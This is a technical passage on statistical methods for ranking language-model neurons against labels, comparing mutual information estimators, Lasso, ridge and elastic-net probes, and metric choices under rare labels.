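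Like F, mutual information has no sign. The mean difference can give the direction for a neuron like B, but a two-sided neuron has no single direction.

### Estimating mutual information from data

The formula requires densities, but a researcher has only a finite list of activations. Gurnee and colleagues used a method from Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, which estimates the densities from distances between neighbouring points. For each example i, the method has three steps:

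1. Find the k-th closest activation among the other examples with the same label, and call the distance to it $d_i$.
2. Count the other examples, whatever their label, whose activations lie within $d_i$ of example i. Call this number $m_i$. It includes the k-th neighbour itself.
3. Compute $I_i = \psi(n) - \psi(n_{y_i}) + \psi(k) - \psi(m_i)$, where n is the number of examples and $n_{y_i}$ is the number with the same label as example i.

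The estimate is the average of $I_i$ over all examples, in nats. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and corrects the bias that comes from taking logarithms of small counts.

The reasoning behind the formula is simple. Mutual information is the average of $\log f_y(x) - \log f(x)$, where $f_y$ is the density in the example's own class. We can estimate a density by dividing the share of points in a small interval by the interval's width. Ross uses the same interval for both densities, so the widths cancel. What remains is approximately

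$$\log \frac{k/m_i}{n_{y_i}/n},$$

which compares the share of nearby examples that have the same label with that label's share of the whole dataset.

Take a positive example with an activation of 2.0, in a dataset of 500 positives and 500 negatives. Let k be 3, and suppose the three closest positives are at 2.1, 1.8 and 2.3. The distance to the third is 0.3, so $m_i$ counts every other example between 1.7 and 2.3. Its contribution depends on how many negatives are in that interval:

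| Negatives in the interval | $m_i$ | Contribution in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 6 | −0.09 |
| 27 | 30 | −1.77 |

If the neuron is unrelated to the label, positive and negative contributions roughly cancel. If it separates the classes completely, every example contributes about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The estimate is much less sensitive to extreme activations than correlation is. Changing one activation in a thousand to 50 reduced neuron B's F by more than 90%, but it would change the estimated mutual information by roughly 0.01 nats at most.

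### Comparison with binning

An older approach sorts the activations into bins and counts how many examples of each class fall into each bin. The score depends heavily on the size of the bins. Every neuron gets the maximum score if each bin holds one example, because each bin then appears to determine the label perfectly, and every neuron scores zero if a single bin holds all the examples.

Ross compared the nearest-neighbour method with binning on artificial data whose mutual information he could calculate exactly. The label had three values, and the continuous variable followed either a normal distribution or a "square wave" distribution within each class. He generated 100 datasets of each kind. The nearest-neighbour method was consistently accurate when k was small. Binning overestimated the mutual information with small bins and underestimated it with large ones. In datasets of 10,000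 points, the best bin size was about 100 points for the square-wave data and about 600 for the normal data. No single bin size beat the nearest-neighbour method on both kinds of data.

The nearest-neighbour method in effect gives each example its own bin, narrow where activations are dense and wide where they are sparse. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) makes the same point about a related estimator for two continuous variables, and adds that fixed bins are unreliable when data are scarce.

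Ross's tests measured errors in the estimated values, which matter less for ranking neurons than for measuring their mutual information with the label. If every bin holds the same number of examples, small bins inflate the scores of all unrelated neurons by about the same amount, which doesn't affect their order. Large bins can still change the ranking, because they hide fine detail in some neurons, which lowers only those neurons' scores.

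### Ties and exact zeros

The nearest-neighbour method assumes that no two activations are equal. ReLU neurons and SAE latents violate this assumption because many of their activations are exactly zero. Storing activations at low precision also creates ties. The common bfloat16 format, for example, has only 128 distinct values from 1 up to 2.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has varied positive activations on 400 of 500 positive examples and is exactly zero on the remaining 600 examples (100 positive and 500 negative). Its true mutual information is 0.42 nats. For an example at zero, the third-closest example with the same label (k = 3) is at distance zero, and so are all 599 other zeros, so $m_i$ = 599 and the example contributes −4.8 nats. The average over the dataset is −2.6 nats, although mutual information cannot be negative. Software that replaces negative estimates with zero would place this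 neuron at the bottom of the ranking.

The code in scikit-learn's *_mutual_info.py* avoids this by dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, then adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 10<sup>−10</sup>. The 600 zeros become distinct values very close to zero, with the labels randomly mixed among them. An interval within these values contains positives and negatives in roughly the right proportions, so the estimate is close to 0.42 nats. Because the noise is random, scores can vary slightly between runs unless the researcher fixes the random seed.

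*Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) proposes counting ties directly instead of adding noise. When the k-th neighbour is at distance zero, the estimator replaces k with the number of other examples that have the same activation and label. It was more accurate than adding noise in most of their experiments. Adding noise gave a smaller error in one test with higher-dimensional data, but the result depended heavily on the amount of noise. That criticism may not apply to scikit-learn, because its noise of 10<sup>−10</sup> is too small to blur zeros into real activations. The noise levels named for this test, 0.5 and 0.7, are billions of times larger and do blur them.

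A more serious problem can arise with SAE latents, which researchers often store as sparse matrices to save memory. By default, scikit-learn treats the columns of a sparse matrix as discrete, so each distinct activation value effectively gets its own bin. Suppose a latent is unrelated to a balanced label and is active on 20% of examples, with a different value each time. Each of those values appears to determine the label, so the latent scores about 0.20 bits. A latent that always has the same value when active, and is active on 10% of the positives and none of the negatives, correctly scores only about 0.05 bits. The unrelated latent therefore ranks higher. Converting the matrix to a dense array before scoring avoids the problem.

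### Cost, choice of k and small samples

The method needs a separate neighbour search for every neuron, and in the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues it took about a hundred times as long as mean difference. Partly for this reason, they first filtered neurons by mean difference, which works against neurons with equal class means, where mutual information is most useful. Their models also used GELU, which prevents neurons from having large responses in both directions, and they evaluated the chosen neurons with linear probes. The experiment is a fair test of mutual information for choosing neurons for linear probes, but it gives little evidence about whether mutual information can find other kinds of relationship.

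A larger k reduces random error by averaging over more neighbours, but it also widens the intervals and blurs fine detail. A group of positives must contain more than k examples for the method to detect it reliably. With scikit-learn's default of k = 3, three positives at an isolated activation level each have only two neighbours within the group, so the search for a third extends to the next group of positives and may take in many negatives on the way.

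Small samples cause errors whatever the value of k. *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (2019) explains that no estimator is unbiased for every possible continuous distribution, partly because rare activation values have a disproportionate effect on the result and a small sample contains few of them. The paper also describes a check in which the labels are shuffled and the estimator is run again. Shuffling removes any real relationship, so the remaining scores show how much bias and noise to expect.

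Scikit-learn replaces negative estimates with zero, which also affects a ranking. Random error makes some unrelated neurons score above zero, while the rest tie at exactly zero, so the order of the tied neurons is arbitrary. In the documentation's example, with 100 samples and ten features, six features score zero. Replacing negative estimates also makes the average score over many unrelated neurons slightly too high.

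### Neurons that are informative only in combination

Some neurons carry no information about the label by themselves but are useful alongside others. In one of Guyon and Elisseeff's examples, one variable separates the classes imperfectly and the other doesn't separate them at all, but the two vary together within each class. Suppose neuron 1's activation is the label (0 or 1) plus some noise, and neuron 2's activation is the same noise. Neuron 2 scores zero on every univariate measure, including mutual information, but subtracting it from neuron 1 removes the noise and recovers the label exactly. A linear classifier trained on both neurons can do this by giving them weights of opposite sign.

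Their second example is based on exclusive-or, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Suppose two neurons are each either active (1) or inactive (0), and the label is "yes" when exactly one of them is active:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Label | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 250 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 250 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 250 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 250 |

Each neuron is active on half of the positives and half of the negatives, so its distribution is the same in both classes. Its mean difference, correlation, F-statistic and mutual information with the label are therefore all zero, and its AUC is 0.5. But the two neurons together determine the label completely, so their joint mutual information with it is 1 bit.

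A linear classifier with an L1 penalty can't find this pair either. When both weights are zero, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to each weight is proportional to the covariance between that neuron and the label, which is zero here. The loss is convex, so it has no separate local minima, and zero weights already minimize it. The L1 penalty only makes any other weights worse.

Guyon and Elisseeff recommend adding products of variables to the data when a researcher suspects this kind of dependence. The product of the two neurons is 1 only when both are active, and its correlation with the label is −0.58. A linear model given the product as a third column can reproduce the label exactly, since the label equals $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. Testing every product is difficult because a layer with 16,384 neurons has about 134 million pairs.

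## Lasso coefficients and selecting neurons jointly

Univariate scores rate each neuron separately, so they count two copies of a neuron twice and miss a neuron that helps only in combination with another. A classifier trained on all the neurons at once can handle both cases because each neuron's weight depends on what the other neurons contribute. This also makes the weights harder to interpret, since a neuron can get a weight of zero despite being closely related to the label, or a large weight despite being unrelated to it on its own.

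### The objective and its exact zeros

Let $t_i$ be 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. L1-penalised logistic regression chooses an intercept b and a weight $w_j$ for each neuron to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i \log\left(1 + e^{-t_i (b + \sum_j w_j x_{ij})}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The first term is the logistic loss, which is small when the probe confidently gives the right answer. The factor $c_i$ weights example $i$ and is normally 1. The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. A neuron's score is $|w_j|$. Lasso originally referred to the version with squared error instead of logistic loss, but interpretability researchers use the name for both.

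The exact zeros come from the corner that $|w_j|$ has at zero. Let $\hat{p}_i$ be the probability of "yes" that the probe gives to example i, and let

$$g_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i (y_i - \hat{p}_i)\, x_{ij},$$

which is the covariance between neuron j and the probe's remaining errors. If $w_j$ is zero, moving it to a small value ε lowers the loss by about $g_j \varepsilon$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda|\varepsilon|$. When $|g_j| \le \lambda$, no move in either direction pays for itself, so the weight stays at exactly zero. A squared penalty behaves differently. It rises by only $\lambda\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible for small ε, so almost every neuron gets a non-zero weight.

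Lasso can set nearly all the coefficients to zero. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* trained six L1 probes on 348,160 neurons each, and each probe ended with between two and nine non-zero weights. All the other neurons tie at zero, so the coefficients rank only a handful.

### Penalty strength, standardisation and class weights

At a high enough λ, every weight is zero. As λ falls, the neuron with the largest covariance with the label enters the probe first. That covariance is $pqD$, so on raw activations this is always the neuron at the top of the mean-difference ranking. Lowering λ further brings in more neurons and can change the order of those already in. Researchers usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one whose probe predicts best on held-out data. Gurnee and colleagues found this impractical to repeat for every label, so they tuned their settings on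 a small subset of models and labels and reused them for the rest. Scikit-learn sets the penalty's strength with a parameter C that multiplies the summed loss, which makes λ equal to 1/(nC). Collecting ten times as many examples while keeping C fixed therefore weakens the penalty tenfold.

Standardisation matters because the penalty applies to the weight, and a neuron with small activations needs a large weight to have the same effect. In the example from the discussion of mean difference, neuron A has a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and neuron B has a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. As λ decreases, A enters the probe at 0.5 and B at 0.25 on raw activations. After standardisation, B enters at 0.35 and A at 0.12. Weakening the penalty can also reverse the ranking on raw activations. With no penalty and normally distributed activations, logistic regression on each neuron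 alone gives a coefficient of $D/W$, which is 0.125 for A and 4 for B.

Class weights set the factors $c_i$. Gurnee and colleagues gave all their classifiers balanced weights, which make the two classes count equally in total. If 1% of examples are positive, each positive then counts as much as 99 negatives, so missing a positive adds far more to the loss than a false alarm does. This pushes the probe towards recall. Balancing also effectively weakens the penalty. A neuron enters when its weighted covariance with the label exceeds λ, and balancing raises that covariance from $0.0099D$ to $0.25D$, so neurons with gaps 25 times smaller can enter at the same λ.

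### Uncorrelated neurons: the Lasso ranks by correlation

The difference between the Lasso and the univariate scores is easiest to see by first removing it. Standardise the neurons and the label, use squared error, and suppose that no two neurons are correlated. The objective is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|.$$

Expanding the square produces a product term for every pair of neurons, and these terms vanish because the neurons are uncorrelated. Apart from a constant, what remains is a separate problem for each neuron:

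$$\tfrac{1}{2}w_j^2 - r_j w_j + \lambda |w_j|,$$

where $r_j$ is the neuron's correlation with the label. For positive $w_j$ the slope is $w_j - r_j + \lambda$, which is zero at $w_j = r_j - \lambda$. For negative $w_j$ the solution is $r_j + \lambda$. If $|r_j|$ is below λ, neither solution has the right sign and the minimum is at zero. Together,

$$w_j = \text{sign}(r_j)\,\max(|r_j| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

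Statisticians call this soft thresholding. With λ = 0.1, correlations of 0.71, −0.40, 0.24 and 0.05 become coefficients of 0.61, −0.30, 0.14 and 0. The order is the same as for correlation, except that the weakest neurons tie at zero.

With squared error and standardised data, the Lasso can rank neurons differently from correlation only because neurons are correlated with each other. Logistic loss adds a smaller difference, because it hardly changes once an example is confidently classified correctly. Very high activations on positive examples therefore affect it less than they affect correlation.

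When neurons are correlated, the same formula holds with $r_j$ replaced by

$$u_j = r_j - \sum_{k \neq j} r_{jk} w_k,$$

where $r_{jk}$ is the correlation between neurons j and k. The sum is the part of neuron j's correlation with the label that the other neurons in the probe already account for. A common algorithm, coordinate descent, applies this update to one neuron after another until the weights stop changing.

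### Duplicates

Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.999 with each other and about 0.70 with the label. A third neuron is uncorrelated with both and has a correlation of 0.30 with the label. A univariate ranking puts the two near-identical neurons first and second. Together they explain about 49% of the label's variance, roughly the same as either one alone. Replacing one of them with the third neuron raises this to about 58%.

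The Lasso with λ = 0.1 gives only one of the two copies a nonzero weight. In a sample where the copies' correlations with the label are 0.7005 and 0.6995, the first copy gets a weight of 0.6005. The second copy's $u_j$ is then 0.6995 − 0.999 × 0.6005 = 0.0996, just under λ, so its weight is zero. The third neuron gets a weight of 0.20 and ranks second.

The choice between the copies depends on a gap of 0.001. With 1,000 examples, chance alone typically produces a gap of about that size between two copies that are equally good, so a new sample could reverse the choice. If both copies have non-zero weights, the weights differ by

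$$\frac{r_1 - r_2}{1 - r_{12}},$$

so a correlation of 0.999 magnifies the gap a thousandfold. For exact copies, every way of dividing the weight between them has the same loss and the same penalty, and the result depends on the solver. This instability also appears in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, where repeated runs on resampled data selected only partly overlapping sets.

### Suppressors

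The opposite case is a neuron with no association of its own that gets a large weight. Take the earlier pair in which a signal neuron's activation is the label plus noise and a noise neuron's activation is the same noise. Statisticians call the noise neuron a suppressor, because subtracting it removes the noise. If half the examples are positive and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the signal neuron has a correlation of 0.45 with the label and 0.89 with the noise neuron. The Lasso coefficients on standardised data are:

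| λ | Signal neuron | Noise neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.29 | −1.05 |
| 0.01 | 2.14 | −1.91 |

At λ = 0.3, the penalty outweighs the reduction in error from the subtraction. When λ falls below about 0.21, the noise neuron enters the model, and its weight soon approaches the signal neuron's in magnitude.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) give an example with two measured channels in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The class averages differ by 1.5 in the first channel and are equal in the second, and the channels have a negative covariance. The best linear classifier can give the second channel the larger weight, with a positive sign, so we can't tell from the weight's size or sign that the channel contains no signal.

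This happens because the weights describe how to combine the channels to recover the label, which includes cancelling noise. To find where the label has an effect, we instead need to know how each channel depends on the label. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding which brain tissue to remove, who needs to know where a function originates.

They correct the weights by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the channels. Up to a constant, this gives each channel's covariance with the classifier's output. In the example above, the output is the signal neuron minus the noise neuron, which equals the label, so the noise neuron gets zero. In least-squares regression without a penalty, the errors are uncorrelated with every neuron, so a neuron's covariance with the output equals its covariance with the label, $pqD$. The corrected weights therefore rank neurons exactly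 as mean difference does.

Researchers should therefore keep the suppressor if they want a good small probe, but discard it if they want neurons that respond to the concept.

### Ridge and elastic net

Ridge regression replaces the L1 penalty with a squared (L2) penalty, $\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$. Two weights of 0.3 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 0.6, so copies of a neuron share the weight. Fan and colleagues describe L2 as suited to finding groups of neurons that jointly represent a concept, and L1 to finding a few specialised neurons.

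The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie introduced in *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* (2005), uses both penalties. The L1 part sets weak neurons to zero, and the L2 part spreads weight over correlated ones. The difference between two copies' weights becomes $(r_1 - r_2)/(1 - r_{12} + \lambda_2)$, so even a small $\lambda_2$ stops the denominator from approaching zero. For the three neurons in the duplicate example, with each penalty at 0.1, the scores are:

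| | Correlation | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.7005 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Copy 2 | 0.6995 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Third neuron | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Sharing weight among the neurons in a large group can make each of them rank too low. If ten neurons are exact copies, each with a correlation of 0.70 with the label, ridge gives each a weight of 0.07, while the third neuron keeps its weight of 0.27. The third neuron then ranks above all ten, although each copy is a far better predictor. The elastic net has the same weakness. A low rank under either method can mean that a neuron is uninformative or that it has many substitutes.

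### Adaptive thresholding

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a procedure that partly corrects this by retraining as it removes neurons:

1. Keep the 1,024 neurons in the layer with the largest mean difference.
2. Train an elastic-net logistic regression on them.
3. Keep a smaller number of neurons, those with the largest absolute coefficients.
4. Retrain on these neurons alone, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until only the desired number remains.

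Retraining after each cut shifts the weight of the removed copies onto the remaining ones. Suppose the ten copies and the third neuron are cut from eleven neurons to five, then two, then one, using ridge for simplicity. The first cut leaves the third neuron and four copies, and retraining raises each copy's weight from 0.07 to 0.17. The second cut leaves the third neuron and one copy, whose weight rises to 0.64. The last cut leaves only the copy, whereas a single ridge ranking would have put the third neuron first.

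One run gives a probe for every size on the schedule, which makes the method convenient for studying how performance changes with k. But a neuron removed early can't return, even if it would have been useful in the smaller set.

### Optimal sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues' other method, optimal sparse probing, searches directly for the best set of k neurons. It trains a support vector machine, a linear classifier with the loss $\max(0,\ 1 - t_i(b + \sum_j w_j x_{ij}))$, under an L2 penalty and a strict limit of k non-zero weights. A cutting-plane algorithm does the search:

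1. Train the classifier on one set of k neurons and record the value of its objective.
2. Use the solution to compute a lower bound on the objective for every other set. The bound is a simple linear formula called a cut.
3. Solve an integer program to find the set with the lowest value that all the cuts so far allow.
4. Train on that set and add its cut. Stop when the lowest value the cuts allow equals the best value found, since no other set can then do better.

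The sets chosen for different k need not be nested, unlike the top k neurons of a ranking. The guarantee of optimality covers only sets drawn from the 50 neurons that passed the initial filter, although these still form 2.1 million sets of five. It also applies only to the training data and to one particular L2 penalty, which often has to be quite strong for the algorithm to finish quickly. For larger k, the solver frequently reached its 60-second limit before proving that a set was optimal. Runs averaged 53 seconds, compared with 8 for L1.

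Both procedures begin by filtering on mean difference, which is likely to remove suppressors before joint selection starts. Gurnee and colleagues' experiments therefore tested how well joint methods avoid duplicates, but provided little evidence about how well they find neurons that help only in combination. The team recommends mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for covering many values of k, and optimal sparse probing when a formal guarantee is worth the computing time.

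### When the Lasso finds the right variables

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which the target is a weighted sum of a few relevant variables plus noise, and the method must identify which variables have non-zero weights. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, found a condition that is almost necessary and sufficient for the Lasso to do this as the number of examples grows. If we regress an irrelevant variable on the relevant ones, multiply each coefficient by the sign of that relevant variable's true weight, and add up the results, the total must lie strictly between −1 and 1. This must hold for every irrelevant variable. Zhao and Yu call this the irrepresentable condition because it requires that the relevant variables not jointly reproduce an irrelevant one too well.

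Their smallest example has two relevant variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are independent, and an irrelevant one, $x_3 = \frac{2}{3}x_1 + \frac{2}{3}x_2 + \frac{1}{3}e$, where e is noise. If the true weights are 2 and 3, the total is 4/3 and the condition fails. With unlimited data, the Lasso coefficients are:

| λ | $x_1$ (true weight 2) | $x_2$ (true weight 3) | $x_3$ (true weight 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
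| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.70 | 2.70 | 0.30 |

The irrelevant variable $x_3$ enters the model first and never leaves as λ decreases. It also ranks first by correlation, at 0.89, because it combines the two relevant variables. If the true weights are −2 and 3, the two coefficients cancel to give a total of zero, and the Lasso correctly excludes $x_3$.

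Zhao and Yu attribute the failure to shrinkage. The penalty makes the relevant weights too small, and a correlated irrelevant variable gets a nonzero weight to compensate. They also show that the condition always holds if no two variables have a correlation above a limit slightly below $1/(2q-1)$, where q is the number of relevant variables. For ten relevant variables, the limit is about 0.05. When they drew correlation matrices at random, the condition held for 83% of matrices with 32 variables, 4 of them relevant, and for 20% of matrices with 256 variables, 32 of them relevant.

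Ranking does not require exact recovery. In the last row of the table, the Lasso selects an irrelevant variable but ranks it well below the other two. More generally, *Lasso-type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data* (2008) shows that the estimated weights can still approach the true ones when the irrepresentable condition fails.

### Screening by correlation compared with the Lasso

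Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultrahigh Dimensional Feature Space*, proposed ranking variables by absolute correlation with the target, then applying a method such as the Lasso to the top ones. One of the cutoffs they suggested is to keep n/log n variables, or about 145 for 1,000 examples. They proved that, under certain conditions, the probability that every relevant variable is kept approaches 1 as the dataset grows. A central condition is that each relevant variable's correlation with the target is not too close to zero. Suppressors violate this condition, so they also proposed an iterative version that screens the remaining variables again using the current model's errors.

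*A Comparison of the Lasso and Marginal Regression* (Genovese, Jin and colleagues, 2012) compares the Lasso with marginal regression, which keeps every variable whose correlation with the target exceeds a threshold. Without noise, marginal regression succeeds exactly when every relevant variable has a higher absolute correlation with the target than every irrelevant one. If the relevant variables are correlated with each other, some choice of weights makes it fail, because their contributions to a variable's correlation with the target can cancel. The Lasso's condition for success depends only on the signs of the weights, so for given data it covers more cases. Marginal regression works better when the relevant variables are nearly redundant.

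Their simulations include cases where each method fails and the other succeeds. In one setting, they used 999 variables in blocks of three and 900 examples without noise. Four blocks each contained two relevant variables, with weights 2 and 1 and a correlation of −0.75. The third variable in each block was irrelevant. The table gives the average number of mistakes, with each method's setting chosen ideally:

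| Irrelevant variable's correlation with the two relevant ones | Lasso | Marginal regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.85 and 0.85 | 0 | 4 |
| −0.4 and 0.8 | 4 | 0 |

In the second row, the relevant variable with weight 1 has a covariance of −0.5 with the target, because the other relevant variable cancels most of its effect. The irrelevant variable has a covariance of −0.85, so marginal regression ranks it higher. In the third row, the irrelevant variable has zero covariance with the target, so marginal regression can exclude it, but its total in Zhao and Yu's condition is 1.6. When Genovese and colleagues drew all the variables independently, the two methods had the same error rates, as we would expect from soft thresholding.

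*On the support recovery of marginal regression* (2019) argues that earlier work ruled out general guarantees for screening because it ignored how much the true weights differ in size. If correlations are small, cancellation requires some weights to be much larger than others, so limiting the spread of the weights makes guarantees possible.

### Which assumptions are doubtful for neurons

All these results assume that a few variables produce the target. *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, by Tibshirani, calls even the basic assumptions of the linear model "highly unrealistic". These assumptions fit neurons particularly badly. A text is French before the network reads it, so the neurons respond to the label and do not produce it. There may be no true set of neurons to recover, even if some set predicts the label well.

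The best linear predictor may also use many neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish true statements from false ones, sparse probes did poorly. Performance kept improving until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% accuracy on the best layer. With that many relevant neurons, Zhao and Yu's limit on correlations would be about 0.0005.

Correlations between real neurons far exceed that limit. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in a Gemma model had a correlation above 0.7, in absolute value, with at least one neuron that the probe left out. Meeting Zhao and Yu's limit is sufficient but not necessary for the Lasso to choose correctly, so it may still have chosen the right neurons, but exceeding the limit removes the main reason for trusting that it did.

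A researcher can check for these problems without relying on the theorems. For each selected neuron, they can list its correlation with the label to find suppressors, which have a large coefficient but a correlation near zero, and its highest correlation with any unselected neuron to find possible duplicates. To guard against chance selections, *High Dimensional Variable Selection* (Wasserman and Roeder, 2009) recommends using the Lasso or marginal regression to produce candidate models, choosing one by cross-validation, and then discarding variables with hypothesis tests. The tests need examples that were not used in the selection, since a neuron chosen for its high score will usually look good on the data used to choose it.

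## Rare labels and many candidate neurons

As a label becomes rarer, correlation, F-statistic and mutual information usually fall, even if the neuron behaves the same way within each class. The top-ranked neuron can also change. With few positive examples, some of the thousands of candidate neurons will score well by chance.

### How prevalence changes each score

Consider a neuron with a gap of 2 between the class means and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The table shows its scores in datasets of 10,000 examples, assuming normally distributed activations:

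| Prevalence | Mean difference | Standard error of the difference | Correlation | F | Mutual information (bits) | Label entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 9,998 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 3,599 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 396 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The expected mean difference stays at 2 when only 1% of examples are positive, but its standard error grows fivefold because there are only 100 positive examples. The standard error is $\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}$, so collecting more negatives barely reduces it once the first term is much larger than the second.

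Correlation falls because the variance between the classes, $pqD^2$, shrinks with $p$ while the variance within them stays at 1. Variation among the negatives lowers the score, since they make up nearly all of the data. A neuron that is 1 on every positive and 0 on every negative has a correlation of 1 however rare the label is.

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the label, so dividing by that entropy makes labels of different prevalence easier to compare. Here the neuron removes 49% of the uncertainty about the label at a prevalence of 50%, and 33% at a prevalence of 1%.

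### When a rare label changes the order

If every neuron had the same standard deviation on positives as on negatives, the drop in correlation would not change the ranking. The within-class variance $W = ps_1^2 + qs_0^2$ would not depend on $p$, so neurons would stay in order of $|D|/s_0$. But real neurons often vary more when they are active. The order can then change, because a low $p$ puts almost all the weight in $W$ on $s_0^2$, the variance on negatives.

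Two neurons with a gap of 2 show this:

| | Standard deviation on positives | Standard deviation on negatives | Correlation at 50% | Correlation at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron C | 3 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Neuron D | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Neuron D ranks first by correlation and F-statistic when half the examples are positive, and neuron C ranks first when 1% are. Their order reverses at a prevalence of about 8.6%, where both have a within-class variance of 1. Mean difference ranks them equally at every prevalence.

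The change of order is useful if the goal is to detect the rare label. With normally distributed activations and the best single threshold, C reaches an F1 of 0.69 at 1% prevalence and D reaches 0.32. C's threshold is then 3.4 standard deviations above its average on negatives, which misses nearly half the positives but excludes almost all the negatives. At 50% prevalence, D has the higher F1, 0.84 against 0.77. AUC ranks D first at both prevalences, 0.92 against 0.74, so a researcher who relied on it would choose the worse detector of the rare label. Mutual information ranks C first at both, partly because strongly negative activations of C are also evidence for the label, though a single threshold can't use them.

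Researchers often balance a dataset by discarding negatives until the classes are equal in size. This changes the ranking to the one for 50% prevalence, which may be wrong for ordinary text. They can check this without collecting new data by computing the correlation at any prevalence p from each neuron's mean and standard deviation in the two classes.

### What balanced class weights change

At 1% prevalence, negatives supply 99% of the terms in the logistic loss. A classifier that ignores the neurons and gives every example a 1% probability has an average loss of 0.056 nats, compared with 0.69 nats for the equivalent classifier on balanced data. A perfect probe can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.056 nats. Balanced class weights remove this difference between rare and balanced labels.

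They also move the decision threshold. For the neuron with a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, logistic regression on unweighted data gives log-odds of $2x - 2 - \ln 99$. Balancing removes the last term and leaves the coefficient at 2. The table shows what happens at 1% prevalence if the probe answers yes whenever its probability exceeds 50%, along with the threshold that gives the best F1:

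| | Threshold on the activation | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 3.3 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Balanced weights | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Best F1 | about 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

All three rows use the same neuron and rank the examples identically, so a poor F1 can come from a badly placed threshold rather than a badly chosen neuron. It is safer to tune the threshold on separate data before comparing neurons.

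Balanced weights leave the coefficient unchanged here because logistic regression exactly fits two normal distributions with equal spread. When the spreads differ, as with neuron C, the weights can change the coefficient too, but they don't necessarily restore the order for 50% prevalence. Software usually standardises the neurons without class weights, so C still has the smaller overall standard deviation and enters an L1 probe before D. The weights also add no information, and they make the probe more sensitive to a single unusual positive.

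### Precision at low prevalence

Prevalence can also reverse the verdict on a finished detector. Suppose a detector finds 90% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives:

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

Precision falls sharply because there are 99 times as many negatives, which produce the false alarms, as positives. To bring precision back to 0.95, the detector would have to flag only 0.05% of negatives. Accuracy rises slightly, and AUC is the same in both rows.

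A probe that is accurate on balanced data can have low precision when the label is rare. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained probes on equal numbers of human and AI-written texts in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*. Accuracy ranged from 90.5% to 98.8%, depending on which model wrote the AI texts. If the error rate is the same for both classes and only 1% of texts are AI-written, precision is about 0.09 at the lowest accuracy and 0.45 at the highest.

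### Sanity checks for metrics

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics that researchers use to judge whether a description such as "dogs" fits a neuron. Each metric compares the neuron's activations with labels for the described concept. The team damaged correct labels in two ways and checked whether the metric's score fell:

- In the missing labels test, they removed the label from a random half of the positive examples, which makes the concept too specific.
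- In the extra labels test, they added the label to random negatives until the number of positives doubled, which makes the concept too general.

Each metric was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a fall of more than 0.001 counted as detecting the damage. To pass, a metric had to detect it in over 90% of cases in both tests. The cases were real units from vision and language models, and simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

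The team treats the neuron as the truth and the label as a prediction of it, so their "recall" is the precision of the neuron as a detector, and their "inverse AUC" is its AUC. The table uses the detector's names and shows how often each metric detected the damage on real units:

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | passes |
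| Mean difference | 60% | 99% | fails missing labels |
| AUC | 53% | 100% | fails missing labels |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | fails missing labels |
| Precision | 99% | 0% | fails extra labels |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fails both |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64% | 49% | fails both |

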